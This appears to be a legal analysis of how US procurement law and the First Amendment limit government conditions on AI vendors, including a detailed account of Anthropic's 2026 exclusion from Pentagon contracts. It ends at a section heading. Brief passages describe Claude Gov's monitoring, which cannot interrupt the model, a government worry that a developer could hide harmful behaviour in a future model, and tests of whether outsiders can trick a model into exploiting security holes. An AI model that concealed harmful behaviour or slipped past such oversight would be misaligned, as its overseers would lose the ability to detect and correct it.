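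The Supreme Court rejected both positions, by seven votes to two. A contractor must first prove that speech on a matter of public concern motivated the decision to end the contract. The government can still win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway. If speech was the real reason, a court weighs the contractor's freedom to speak against the government's interest in running its services, and defers to officials' reasonable view of that interest. The majority noted that the county would have faced strict scrutiny, a harder test, if it had punished Umbehr for political speech by using its power as a government rather than as a customer.

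The other case, *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, involved a towing company that had been on an Illinois city's police rotation list since 1965. According to its complaint, the city dropped the company after its owner displayed posters for the mayor's opponent and refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed, also 7–2. It declined to give contractors less protection than government employees just because contractors depend less on government work, since judges would then have to measure how dependent each one was. In principle, then, an AI company has this protection even if it earns little from federal contracts.

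The protection has gaps. In *Umbehr* the Court expressly left open whether a company bidding for a new contract can sue if it has no existing relationship with the government. In *O'Hare* it listed many legitimate reasons for changing suppliers, such as encouraging competition or trying someone new, and officials can usually cite one.

Cases can also end before a judge rules on the government's motive. In 2019 Amazon sued over a $10 billion military cloud-computing contract that had gone to Microsoft, claiming that President Trump had improperly steered it away to punish Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who owns *The Washington Post*. The suit was dismissed after the Pentagon drew up a new contract and gave Amazon part of it, according to the Brennan Center. Anthropic's 2026 dispute over its exclusion from Pentagon contracts has gone further and produced two conflicting rulings.

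### The neutrality order as a product specification

Shortly after Trump signed the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that it falls "squarely" on the *Rust* side of the line. In his view, the Unbiased AI Principles work as product specifications that apply to the models an agency buys and not to the vendor's whole business, so the government is only deciding what its money pays for. The order also requires no pledge, so a company can sell a neutral model to the Energy Department while publicly calling neutrality a foolish goal.

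*Velazquez* would not help a vendor much. A federal employee who uses a model to summarize a report or draft a letter is doing the government's work, and the government can choose its own tools. The case would be relevant if the government paid for a model that private people used to speak for themselves. If a federal grant bought chatbots for legal aid offices and required that the chatbots never question a statute's validity, the facts would be very close to those of *Velazquez*.

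Rozenshtein thinks a developer's best objection would be that it cannot realistically maintain separate models, so the federal specification would change the product that everyone uses. That could violate either the company's speech rights or its users' right to receive the output. He answers that developers mostly encode intentional judgments in the later stages of training, where a separate government version is feasible, though "not trivial". He adds that vendors can also comply by disclosure, and that Anthropic and xAI already publish their system prompts.

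Whether those answers work depends on what the vendor has to change. Developers first train a base model on enormous amounts of text, at great expense, and usually use it for all their customers. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further to behave in a certain way, and add system prompts and filters. A separate system prompt for agencies costs almost nothing, and Anthropic's consumer app already has its own. A separately fine-tuned version takes more work, and the developer has to test it again.

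The neutrality principle therefore allows a vendor to leave the public's version unchanged. The truth-seeking principle is harder to confine to the government's version because it is not limited to intentional choices and has no disclosure option. A falsehood that a model absorbed from its training text may persist under any system prompt. The Energy Department's clause raises the same problem for political slant, since it covers unintended slant. If a vendor could fix the slant only by retraining the base model, the clause would affect all of its customers and would be harder to defend as a specification for one customer's purchase.

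The changes could still reach the public, as the Brennan Center warned, whatever legal options a vendor has. Maintaining one version of a model costs less than maintaining two, and companies have other reasons to please the administration.

This argument is weaker in court. The charities in the 1983 case also had to maintain a separate affiliate, and the Court did not consider that "unduly burdensome". The broadcasters won in 1984 because the law left them no way to separate federal money from their own. A vendor that gives everyone the government's version because it is simpler has made a business decision. To win, it would probably need engineering evidence that a separate version was impossible or ruinously expensive, and it could not show that about a system prompt. Rozenshtein's reading of the order's text is the more convincing one.

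Officials could still misuse the order when enforcing it. The Brennan Center asks whether, if a chatbot's answer offended the administration and went viral, officials would threaten to withhold contracts until the company made bigger changes. If they demanded changes to the public chatbot, they would no longer be specifying a product the government is buying. Rozenshtein similarly writes in Lawfare that the order's good qualities depend on officials following it and not using procurement as a "cudgel" against companies they consider too left-wing.

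A company in that position would rely on *Umbehr*, and the government's purchases of Grok could help its case. If an agency kept buying a model that had promoted the "white genocide" claim but dropped a competitor over a milder fault, a judge could infer that the neutrality rule was a pretext.

### Conditions that the president sets alone

The Supreme Court developed these rules for conditions that Congress wrote or authorized an agency to write. Huberfeld and Lawrence argue that judges should be more suspicious when the executive branch imposes a condition without authority from Congress. Such a condition needs no debate or vote, and officials can aim it at one target or keep it secret. Huberfeld and Lawrence also warn against too much scrutiny, because agencies attach small conditions to money every day and could not work if judges second-guessed them all.

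Judges cited the 2013 prostitution-pledge ruling in 46 published decisions in 2025, compared with about a dozen in a typical earlier year, according to Huberfeld and Lawrence. The Justice Department has argued that limits on the conditions Congress may set do not bind the president. One trial judge accepted a version of that argument and rejected the law firm WilmerHale's claim that an order against it violated the Constitution's spending clause. Another judge applied the 2013 ruling to a similar order against the firm Jenner & Block. The federal appeals court in Washington heard the law firms' cases in May 2026.

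Huberfeld and Lawrence suggest two warning signs that an executive condition is reaching outside the program. One is that the condition comes from someone who does not normally run the program, such as the president or the attorney general. The other is that it ties together money from many programs or agencies to increase the pressure.

The neutrality order shows both signs to some degree, since the president signed it and it covers language-model purchases across the government, but neither sign counts for much here. The professors acknowledge that presidents routinely set priorities for agencies by executive order, and that it is unusual for a president to direct particular awards. The order also contains no threat to a vendor's other business with the government. An official who threatened to cancel all of a company's federal contracts over one model's answers would be doing what the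 professors call pooling.

The closest recent test of a condition on a company's whole business concerns diversity programs. A January 2025 executive order makes recipients of federal funds certify that they operate no DEI programs that violate federal anti-discrimination law. The certification covers everything the recipient does, including work without federal money, so it resembles the condition the Supreme Court struck down in 2013. In *National Urban League v. Trump*, however, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., rejected the argument that the certification was an unlawful threat against speech, partly because it addressed only programs that were already illegal. In *Chicago Women in Trades v. Trump*, a federal judge in Illinois doubted that ending government funding counts as coercion.

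A third ruling went against the government. The housing and health departments had barred grant recipients from using the money for programs that promote "gender ideology", DEI or elective abortion. In a suit by the Rhode Island Coalition Against Domestic Violence, Judge Melissa DuBose found that these conditions probably violated the First Amendment. According to Huberfeld and Lawrence, she reasoned that officials had added them to programs Congress had already established and had excluded a whole class of work because of its viewpoint. All three rulings are 2025 decisions by trial judges, and no other court has to follow them.

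### Three safety requirements, each drafted three ways

The same test applies to the three sample requirements for frontier models. The government could write each one to cover its own copy of a model, all of the vendor's models, or the vendor's public statements. No court has ruled on any of the nine resulting clauses, so the table gives the most likely result for each.

| Requirement | Government's copy only | All of the vendor's models | Vendor's public statements |
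|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Test for dangerous capabilities | Valid, as a quality check on the goods | Probably no free-speech problem, because testing is conduct | Invalid if the vendor must publicly endorse mandatory testing |
| (b) Write a safety report | Valid, as documentation for the customer | Doubtful, especially for opinions about risk | Invalid if the vendor must adopt the government's view of the risk |
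| (c) Refuse requests for mass-casualty weapons instructions | Valid, much like the library filters | Must probably pass strict scrutiny if the output is protected speech | Invalid if the vendor may not criticize the rule |

Clauses limited to the government's copy of the model are the safest legally, but some protect the public more than others. Requirement (c) does very little when limited this way, because someone who wants to build a weapon will use the public version, not a federal employee's account. Some federal buyers, such as a biodefense laboratory, might also want a model that refuses less.

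Requirement (a) does more, because the government's copy normally shares its base model with the commercial product. Tests on one would reveal a good deal about what the other can do. But agencies often buy models that are already on the market, so the results could arrive months after the public got access. A contract that covered future versions would reduce the delay.

For requirement (b), an agency could publish the report itself if the contract gave it the right to. The vendor would be writing for a customer, and the government would address the public. That would achieve most of what a disclosure law aims for without compelling the company to publish anything. Vendors would object that the reports contain trade secrets.

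The government might try to extend its conditions by defining the product as the underlying base model, regardless of who uses it. That would be reasonable for testing requirements, since the tests are run on the base model anyway. But for requirements about what the model refuses, it would amount to regulating the public chatbot through a product specification, and a judge could quote Justice Kennedy's warning against reducing the First Amendment to a semantic exercise.

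Clauses on public statements would fail for the same reason the prostitution pledge did, and would not make any model safer. Extending (b) or (c) to everything the vendor sells would leave the government little better off than if it had passed a law. The vendor could refuse the contract, but the aid groups won even though they could have refused their grants. Such a clause would also not reach any developer that does not want federal business.

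The diversity ruling from Washington suggests a narrower version, in which a vendor certifies that its products do not violate existing law, including the federal crime of teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction. This version would be easier to defend but would add few new obligations, because the crime depends on what the teacher knows or intends.

Requirement (a) is the exception, because the unconstitutional conditions doctrine protects constitutional rights and a company has no obvious First Amendment right to skip a laboratory test. The government could therefore require its contractors to test every frontier model they develop, including those no agency buys, with little risk under the speech cases. If a vendor also had to wait for an official's approval before releasing a model, it could again argue prior restraint. Otherwise it would have to object on other grounds, most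 likely that the president's power to set terms for contractors does not extend to products the government is not buying.

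## How far the president's purchasing power reaches: past contractor mandates

That objection would arise even for a condition unrelated to speech, because Congress controls federal purchasing. In 1940 the Supreme Court confirmed that the government may choose its suppliers and set the terms of its purchases. The lead opinion in the Eleventh Circuit's *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022) adds that this power belongs first to Congress. A president who sets a safety condition by executive order therefore needs a statute that authorizes it. Presidents usually rely on the Procurement Act, formally the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949.

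### What the Procurement Act allows

Congress passed the Act after a commission found "shocking instances of wasteful practices" in the government's supply operations. The Act created the General Services Administration to centralize buying. Its purpose, stated in section 101, is to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for acquiring goods and services. Section 121(a) lets the president issue policies he considers necessary to "carry out" the Act, as long as they are consistent with it. Courts disagree about whether the president may do anything that serves the purpose in section 101, or may only direct agencies in applying the detailed buying rules in the rest of the Act.

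Early orders under the Act were modest. Harry Truman set up a council on fire hazards, and Dwight Eisenhower told agencies to get new flags when Hawaii became a state. According to the Sixth Circuit in *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023), Jimmy Carter was the first president to expressly rely on the Act to set rules for contractors. In 1978 he ordered them to follow federal wage and price standards to help fight inflation.

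The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld Carter's order in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). The court required a "sufficiently close nexus" between the order and the economy and efficiency of federal purchasing, and said the Act was not a "blank check". The order could raise the government's costs at first by making an agency reject the lowest bidder, but the court accepted the argument that contractors' compliance would slow inflation and so reduce later costs. It also read "economy" and "efficiency" to include the quality and suitability of what the government buys, which helps anyone drafting a safety term.

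Presidents have used the power heavily since then. Murphy (2022), in *Improving Economy and Efficiency in Federal Contracting*, counts 35 executive orders that relied on the Act between 1993 and March 2022 and finds that their scope widened.

### The equal-employment order

The best-known contractor mandate is Executive Order 11246, which Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965. It put a ban on race discrimination into federal contracts and required contractors to commit to affirmative action in hiring. Johnson cited only "the Constitution and statutes of the United States", without naming the Procurement Act. In 1971 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia suggested that the Act could support orders of this kind, because contractors who shut out minority workers shrink the pool of labor, which raises the government's costs and delays its projects.

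The Supreme Court was less sure in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), where it called the source of authority for the anti-discrimination orders "somewhat obscure" and noted that the Procurement Act does not mention employment discrimination. It left the question open, and Johnson's order continued for almost half a century more. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already prohibited much of the same conduct, so a successful challenge to the order would have had less effect.

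President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, in the same executive order that introduced the diversity certification for recipients of federal funds. Officials then removed the related clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard rulebook for contracts. Littler's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration's Broad Attack on DEI* notes that in February 2025 a judge blocked other parts of Trump's diversity orders but not the revocation.

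In March 2026 Trump used contract terms for the opposite purpose. Executive Order 14398 requires a clause barring contractors from "racially discriminatory DEI activities". The council that writes the procurement rules estimated the clause would cover more than 34,000 vendors, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Contractors Face Uncertainty* (2026). If a vendor refuses to add the clause to an existing contract, officials are to consider ending that contract.

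A federal judge in Maryland declined to block the order in October 2026. Arnold & Porter's *DEI-Fined* (2026) reports that Judge Adam Abelson read the clause as covering only intentional discrimination, which is already illegal. The National Law Review's *Court Declines to Block Federal Contractor DEI Order* reports that he also read it as applying only to work under the contract that contains it. Opponents have also argued that the order exceeds the president's authority under the Procurement Act, but the motion before Abelson challenged the order itself only on constitutional grounds.

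### Strikes and workplace notices

Two labor cases from the D.C. Circuit show where its test is strict and where it is loose. In March 1995 Bill Clinton ordered that employers with federal contracts above $100,000 could lose their eligibility if they hired permanent replacements for workers on a lawful strike. His administration said the order protected the government against inferior goods. Labor Secretary Robert Reich said he did not want troops in Bosnia driving on "tires made by rookies and replacement workers", according to the Deseret News' *Ruling a Blow to Striking Workers*.

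In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the court struck the order down because it conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, under which Congress had left the hiring of permanent replacements as one of the "economic weapons" available to employers in a labor dispute. The court did not need to find the link to efficiency too weak. It also refused to treat the order as an ordinary purchasing decision, because the order set a broad policy for federal contracts in general. In seeking a rehearing, the government cited a section under which the Procurement Act's authority is "paramount" to other laws. The judges replied that the government had already conceded that an executive order could not conflict with a prohibition in another statute.

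In 2001 George W. Bush required contractors to put up notices telling employees that they did not have to join a union or pay dues for union activities unrelated to representing them. He reasoned that workers who know their rights are more productive. A training organization and three unions sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *UAW–Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003). Judge Stephen Williams acknowledged that the link to productivity "may seem attenuated" and that someone could argue "with a straight face" that the notices would have no effect on productivity or would reduce it, but he found the link sufficient under *Kahn*'s lenient standard. The order also survived the labor-law challenge that had defeated Clinton's order, because the National Labor Relations Board had already decided that the labor statute neither required nor prohibited such notices.

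*Chao* decided only whether the president had the power to impose the notice, because the plaintiffs did not bring a separate First Amendment claim. It is therefore at most a partial precedent for making AI vendors publish a safety report.

In 1981 the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and Virginia, was less lenient. It assumed that *Kahn*'s test was right but found an anti-discrimination requirement too remote from procurement costs to pass.

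### The vaccine mandate

The lenient approach faced its most serious challenge during the COVID-19 pandemic. On September 9, 2021, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14042, which required a contract clause obliging contractors to follow safety guidance that a federal task force had not yet written. The guidance, issued two weeks later, required vaccination for employees who worked on or in connection with a covered contract, and for anyone who shared a workplace with them. About a fifth of the US labor force works for a federal contractor. The White House budget office justified the rule by predicting fewer absences and lower labor costs.

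States and contractors sued across the country. Three appeals courts ruled against the mandate and one upheld it.

The Eleventh Circuit ruled first, in August 2022, in a suit by Georgia and six other states. Judge Britt Grant reasoned that section 121(a) lets the president direct how agencies use the powers the Act gives them, and that the statement of purpose adds no further power. Under those powers, an agency can set "specific, output-related standards" so that its purchases have the features it wants, but it can add restrictive conditions only if its own needs or another law justify them. Grant considered the health of every contractor's workforce too far removed from what an agency is buying. Grant also thought that a rule this consequential required clear authorization from Congress, and that unnecessary conditions undermine the Act's goal of open competition by excluding capable bidders.

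In *Kentucky v. Biden*, the Sixth Circuit agreed that a statement of purpose confers no power, and said the government would lose even if it did. The Act aims at an efficient *system* of procurement, meaning the way the government buys, but the vaccine rule was supposed to make the contractors more efficient. The government's lawyer accepted that "system" refers to the government's own operations. The court also rejected the argument that contractors could not challenge the clause because they had agreed to it, since the plaintiffs would lose contracts if they refused.

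The Fifth Circuit relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance. Its judges worried that the government's reasoning would let a president require contractors' employees to take daily vitamins or exercise three times a week.

The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023). Judge Mark Bennett held that the major questions doctrine restrains agencies and does not apply to the president, who answers to voters. In his view, the government was acting as a customer and could insist on fewer absences. He read "system" to include how contractors do the work. He also relied on the fact that Congress reenacted the Procurement Act in 2002 without substantive change, after courts had interpreted it broadly and a year after Bush's order on workplace notices. He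 declined to rule on a hypothetical requirement that workers take vitamins.

That ruling no longer counts as precedent. Biden rescinded the mandate on May 9, 2023, three weeks after the decision. According to the order reproduced in FindLaw's *Mayes v. Biden*, the court vacated its opinion in December because the dispute was over, following the Supreme Court's treatment of three other vaccine cases. The Supreme Court never decided whether the contractor mandate was lawful.

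The law therefore varies by region. The link test still applies in Washington, D.C., where a president would prefer to defend a contractor order. Judges in the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits will look for a specific provision of the Act that supports the condition, and those in the Fifth will ask whether the order raises a major question. The Ninth Circuit, home to most of the leading US AI developers, has no binding ruling. Vendors can often choose where to sue, so a government-wide AI order would probably face its first test in a court that reads the Act narrowly. *A Missed Opportunity*, a student note in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that *Kahn*'s test has no built-in limit and that the courts that blocked the mandate reached the right result through faulty reasoning.

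Presidents have not become more cautious. Trump cited the 1949 Act again in November 2026, in the White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). Tillipman (2026), in *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority*, argues that the order forces contractors to choose between "an existential risk to their business today and contempt proceedings tomorrow".

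### The secure-software attestation

The closest precedent for an AI safety term is a form that software companies had to sign. In 2020 the government discovered that Russian hackers had entered federal networks through a routine update to SolarWinds software. In response, Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 made secure development a condition of selling software to agencies. The budget office implemented the order in a September 2022 memo, M-22-18. The office approved the government-wide form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

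By signing the form, a company attested that it followed certain practices from a National Institute of Standards and Technology framework, including building software in a secured environment, tracking where its code came from, and checking it for vulnerabilities. The chief executive or an authorized employee had to sign. Agencies were supposed to collect the form before using the software.

The government relied mostly on companies' signed assessments of themselves, and no federal inspector visited to confirm the answers. An agency could ask for more evidence, such as a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. A company that knowingly lied risked prosecution or a suit under the False Claims Act. Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, a paper for the industry group SAFECode, that the form was not especially burdensome. His main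 complaint was that it covered only some of the framework's practices.

On January 23, 2026, the Trump administration's budget office canceled the software security attestation requirement in a four-paragraph memo. The office criticized "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real security investment, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), and faulted the old policy for ignoring insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the standard form, but each now sets its own requirements. Morrison Foerster expects this to leave sellers less certain of what the government wants (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026). The form had been mandatory for less than two years, and the administration had already withdrawn a plan to write it into the Federal Acquisition Regulation,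 according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). A finished regulation would have taken longer to undo, since changing one normally requires public notice and comment.

No vendor appears to have challenged the attestation in court, and a challenge would have been difficult. The term covered software that agencies ran on their own networks, which a separate statute, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, already required them to protect. Like the vaccine rule, the attestation concerned how a company worked, but the company's methods directly affected whether its product was safe to install. An AI safety term would often be similar, because what a developer did in training and testing is the best available evidence of how a model will behave.

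### Which AI safety terms would fit

The two readings of the Act give different answers for different terms. No court has tested any of these, and the table leaves aside the speech limits on contract conditions:

| Contract term | Link test (D.C. Circuit) | Narrow reading (Sixth and Eleventh Circuits) |
|---|---|---|
| Test the purchased model for errors, security flaws and resistance to manipulation | Valid | Valid, as a standard for the product |
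| Test the purchased model for help with biological weapons | Probably valid, if the president explains how it saves the government money | Doubtful, unless the agency's own work requires it |
| Publish a safety report on the purchased model | Probably valid | Doubtful, because the agency needs the report but not its publication |
| Test every frontier model the vendor develops | Uncertain | Probably invalid |

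Courts everywhere would uphold a reliability requirement because it describes what the agency is buying. A benefits office can require that a model not invent regulations and demand test results showing that it doesn't.

Tests for risks to the public are harder to justify under the president's purchasing power. The government could argue that a catastrophe involving a contractor's model would cost the Treasury far more than the tests and would interrupt its supply of AI services. This argument has a fair chance in the Washington courts, since it is no more speculative than Carter's claim about inflation. A judge who followed *Kentucky v. Biden* would reject it, because preventing a disaster does not make the government's buying process more efficient. That judge would probably also strike down a requirement to test models that no agency buys, even though the speech cases would allow it.

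Some risks to the public are also risks to the government as a customer. An agency that lets a model work inside its computer systems has good reason to check whether the model can find and exploit security holes, and whether an outsider can trick it into doing so. Tests for dangerous hacking ability therefore fit the Act more easily than tests for help with biological weapons, although a pandemic could do more harm. The agency could refuse to buy an untested model, but on the narrow reading it could not stop the company from releasing that model to everyone else.

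Publishing the results raises a separate problem. *Chrysler* arose because officials planned to release information a contractor had supplied about its workforce. The Supreme Court found that Congress did not have "public disclosure of trade secrets or confidential business information" in mind when it passed the Procurement Act and the other statutes the government cited. A contractual right to publish a vendor's safety report would therefore be safer than relying on an executive order.

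Scale would also matter. The vaccine mandate affected tens of millions of people, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. A testing rule for those companies would look much less sweeping than the mandate that alarmed the Fifth Circuit, though opponents could point to the amount of money invested in the industry.

### What an act of Congress would add

A statute would remove most of these doubts. Congress could require agencies to buy only from developers that test for dangers to the public, and nobody would have to argue about efficiency. Congress has often used purchasing for social ends. The Service Contract Act of 1965 requires service contractors to pay at least the federal minimum wage, and the SECURE Technology Act of 2018 lets agencies reject suppliers that fail certain cybersecurity qualifications.

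The most useful model for AI may be a provision of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, which bars the government from contracting with companies that have criminally violated air pollution standards. The ban applies even if the pollution had nothing to do with the goods being sold. Congress could similarly bar purchases from developers that have broken a safety law, so the condition would also cover their public models. Developers with no federal business would be subject only to the safety law itself.

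A statute would also last longer. One president ended the equal-employment order with a signature, and a short memo ended the software attestation, but repealing a statute takes a vote in both houses. Congress could also resolve conflicts with its own earlier laws, which a president cannot do, as the ruling against Clinton's order in *Reich* showed. But Congress could not waive the First Amendment, so its limits on contract conditions would still apply.

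## Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts and two opposed rulings

Federal statutes let officials exclude a supplier through a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that the supplier's product endangers government systems. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic under two of these statutes. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge in California ruled under one statute that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, but in September an appeals court in Washington ruled under the other that it had not.

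### The contract and its two limits

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the mostly undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work.

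Since March 2025 the military had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that makes it follow human intentions more reliably, safeguards that detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. Claude Gov has weaker safeguards. Its monitor cannot interrupt the model, and it records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see.

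The usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those prohibitions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a term letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In emails to the department, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He added that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where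 a mistake could have grave consequences. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

In a January 9, 2026 memo on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand a general rule, telling the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, regardless of the developer's own restrictions. It would be fairly easy to defend under the Supreme Court's cases on speech conditions, because it applies only to what the government buys and leaves the seller free to criticize the government. The lawsuits concerned what the government did after Anthropic refused the demand.

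### From the ultimatum to the designation

By February the dispute was public. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for firm limits on using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with *The New York Times* on February 12. News reports described the negotiations and quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

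Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 26 Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

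The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then directed his department, in a post on X, to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a boot manufacturer with an Army contract from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

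Several agencies cut off Claude within hours, but the Pentagon produced its formal justification only the following week. On March 2 Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page risk memo. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic learned of it on March 4. That morning Michael sent the company new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

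### Two statutes and two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two laws with similar wording:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defense authorization act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
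| Where a company can sue | A federal trial court | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | The court upheld the designation, 2–1, on September 25, 2026 |

Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks, according to Lawfare. Before 2026 the government had not designated an American company under it. The newer law requires a company to seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice, according to another Lawfare article, so Anthropic could not bring all its claims in one court. It filed both suits on March 9.

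The California suit challenged the designation under § 3252, the president's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, and the steps individual agencies had taken in response. The Washington case concerned only the designation under § 4713.

In court, the Justice Department retreated from Hegseth's post. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, lists the department's assurances that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon and that the § 3252 designation did not stop them from using it to write software for military systems. The department later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the wider ban, but it would not agree to a court order against the ban.

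### Judge Lin's evidence of retaliation

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. Her opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, left open who should decide which military uses of AI are safe, since that is a question of public policy. She noted that both sides agreed the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a vendor that would accept its terms. She had to decide whether the government broke the law by going further. She described the president's order as "a permanent debarment with absolutely no pre- or post-deprivation process", according to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*.

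In August Lin granted summary judgment, ruling without a trial because the evidence left no material fact in dispute. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that the dispute was about a contract, not speech. Lin replied that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public importance, and that Anthropic's statements about limits on military AI clearly did.

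Her evidence of motive came largely from the government's own words and conduct:

- **The announcements.** Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Lin took his and Trump's complaint that the company had tried to "strong-arm" the military to refer to public pressure, because the private negotiations had been courteous.
- **The timing.** The penalties came one day after Amodei's public statement. Officials announced them on social media before anyone had prepared the required findings.
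- **The risk memo.** Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- **Conduct that did not fit the stated fear.** Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before designating it a risk. Michael thought a deal was close a day after the designation. By April the White House was discussing ways to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model.

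The government answered that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the clause privately. Lin found no support for this in the record. The two restrictions had been in place for about two years while the military praised Claude, and no document mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news.

She also relied on a filing in which the government raised the possibility that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by accepting the clause. That inference is weaker than the rest of her evidence, because Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum had made the penalties depend on whether Anthropic accepted it.

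Lin then declined to apply the more lenient test for contractors from the Supreme Court's *Umbehr* decision, because the government acts as a sovereign, not a customer, when it bars a company from every agency and orders private firms to avoid it. She added that Anthropic would win even under the lenient test. At the hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

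### Due process and the older statute

Lin also found that the Constitution required the government to hear from Anthropic before excluding it. The company had lost its right to compete for federal work, and officials had publicly labeled it a danger to the country. She relied on *Hesai*, in which the D.C. Circuit had ruled nine days earlier that the Pentagon must give a company notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a "Chinese military company".

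Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that it could not, and a hearing would probably have exposed the error. Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon deploys it, and the model does not change on its own. An update means replacing the model with a new one, which the Pentagon tests before use.

The government dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might hide harmful behavior in a future model. Lin answered that the department tests each model and decides when to deploy it, so no emergency excused skipping the hearing. She also saw the change of argument as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext.

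She found that Congress had aimed § 3252 at covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary" under the statute. She also found that the department had broken its own procedures. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered one. The rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the department had used one by Michael instead.

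Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. Her order nevertheless set aside the § 3252 designation and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Agencies could still end contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, agreed with Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) still objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose a different vendor, but it does not explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude,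 or why the military's suppliers had to stop buying it.

### Judge Katsas's reading of "manipulate"

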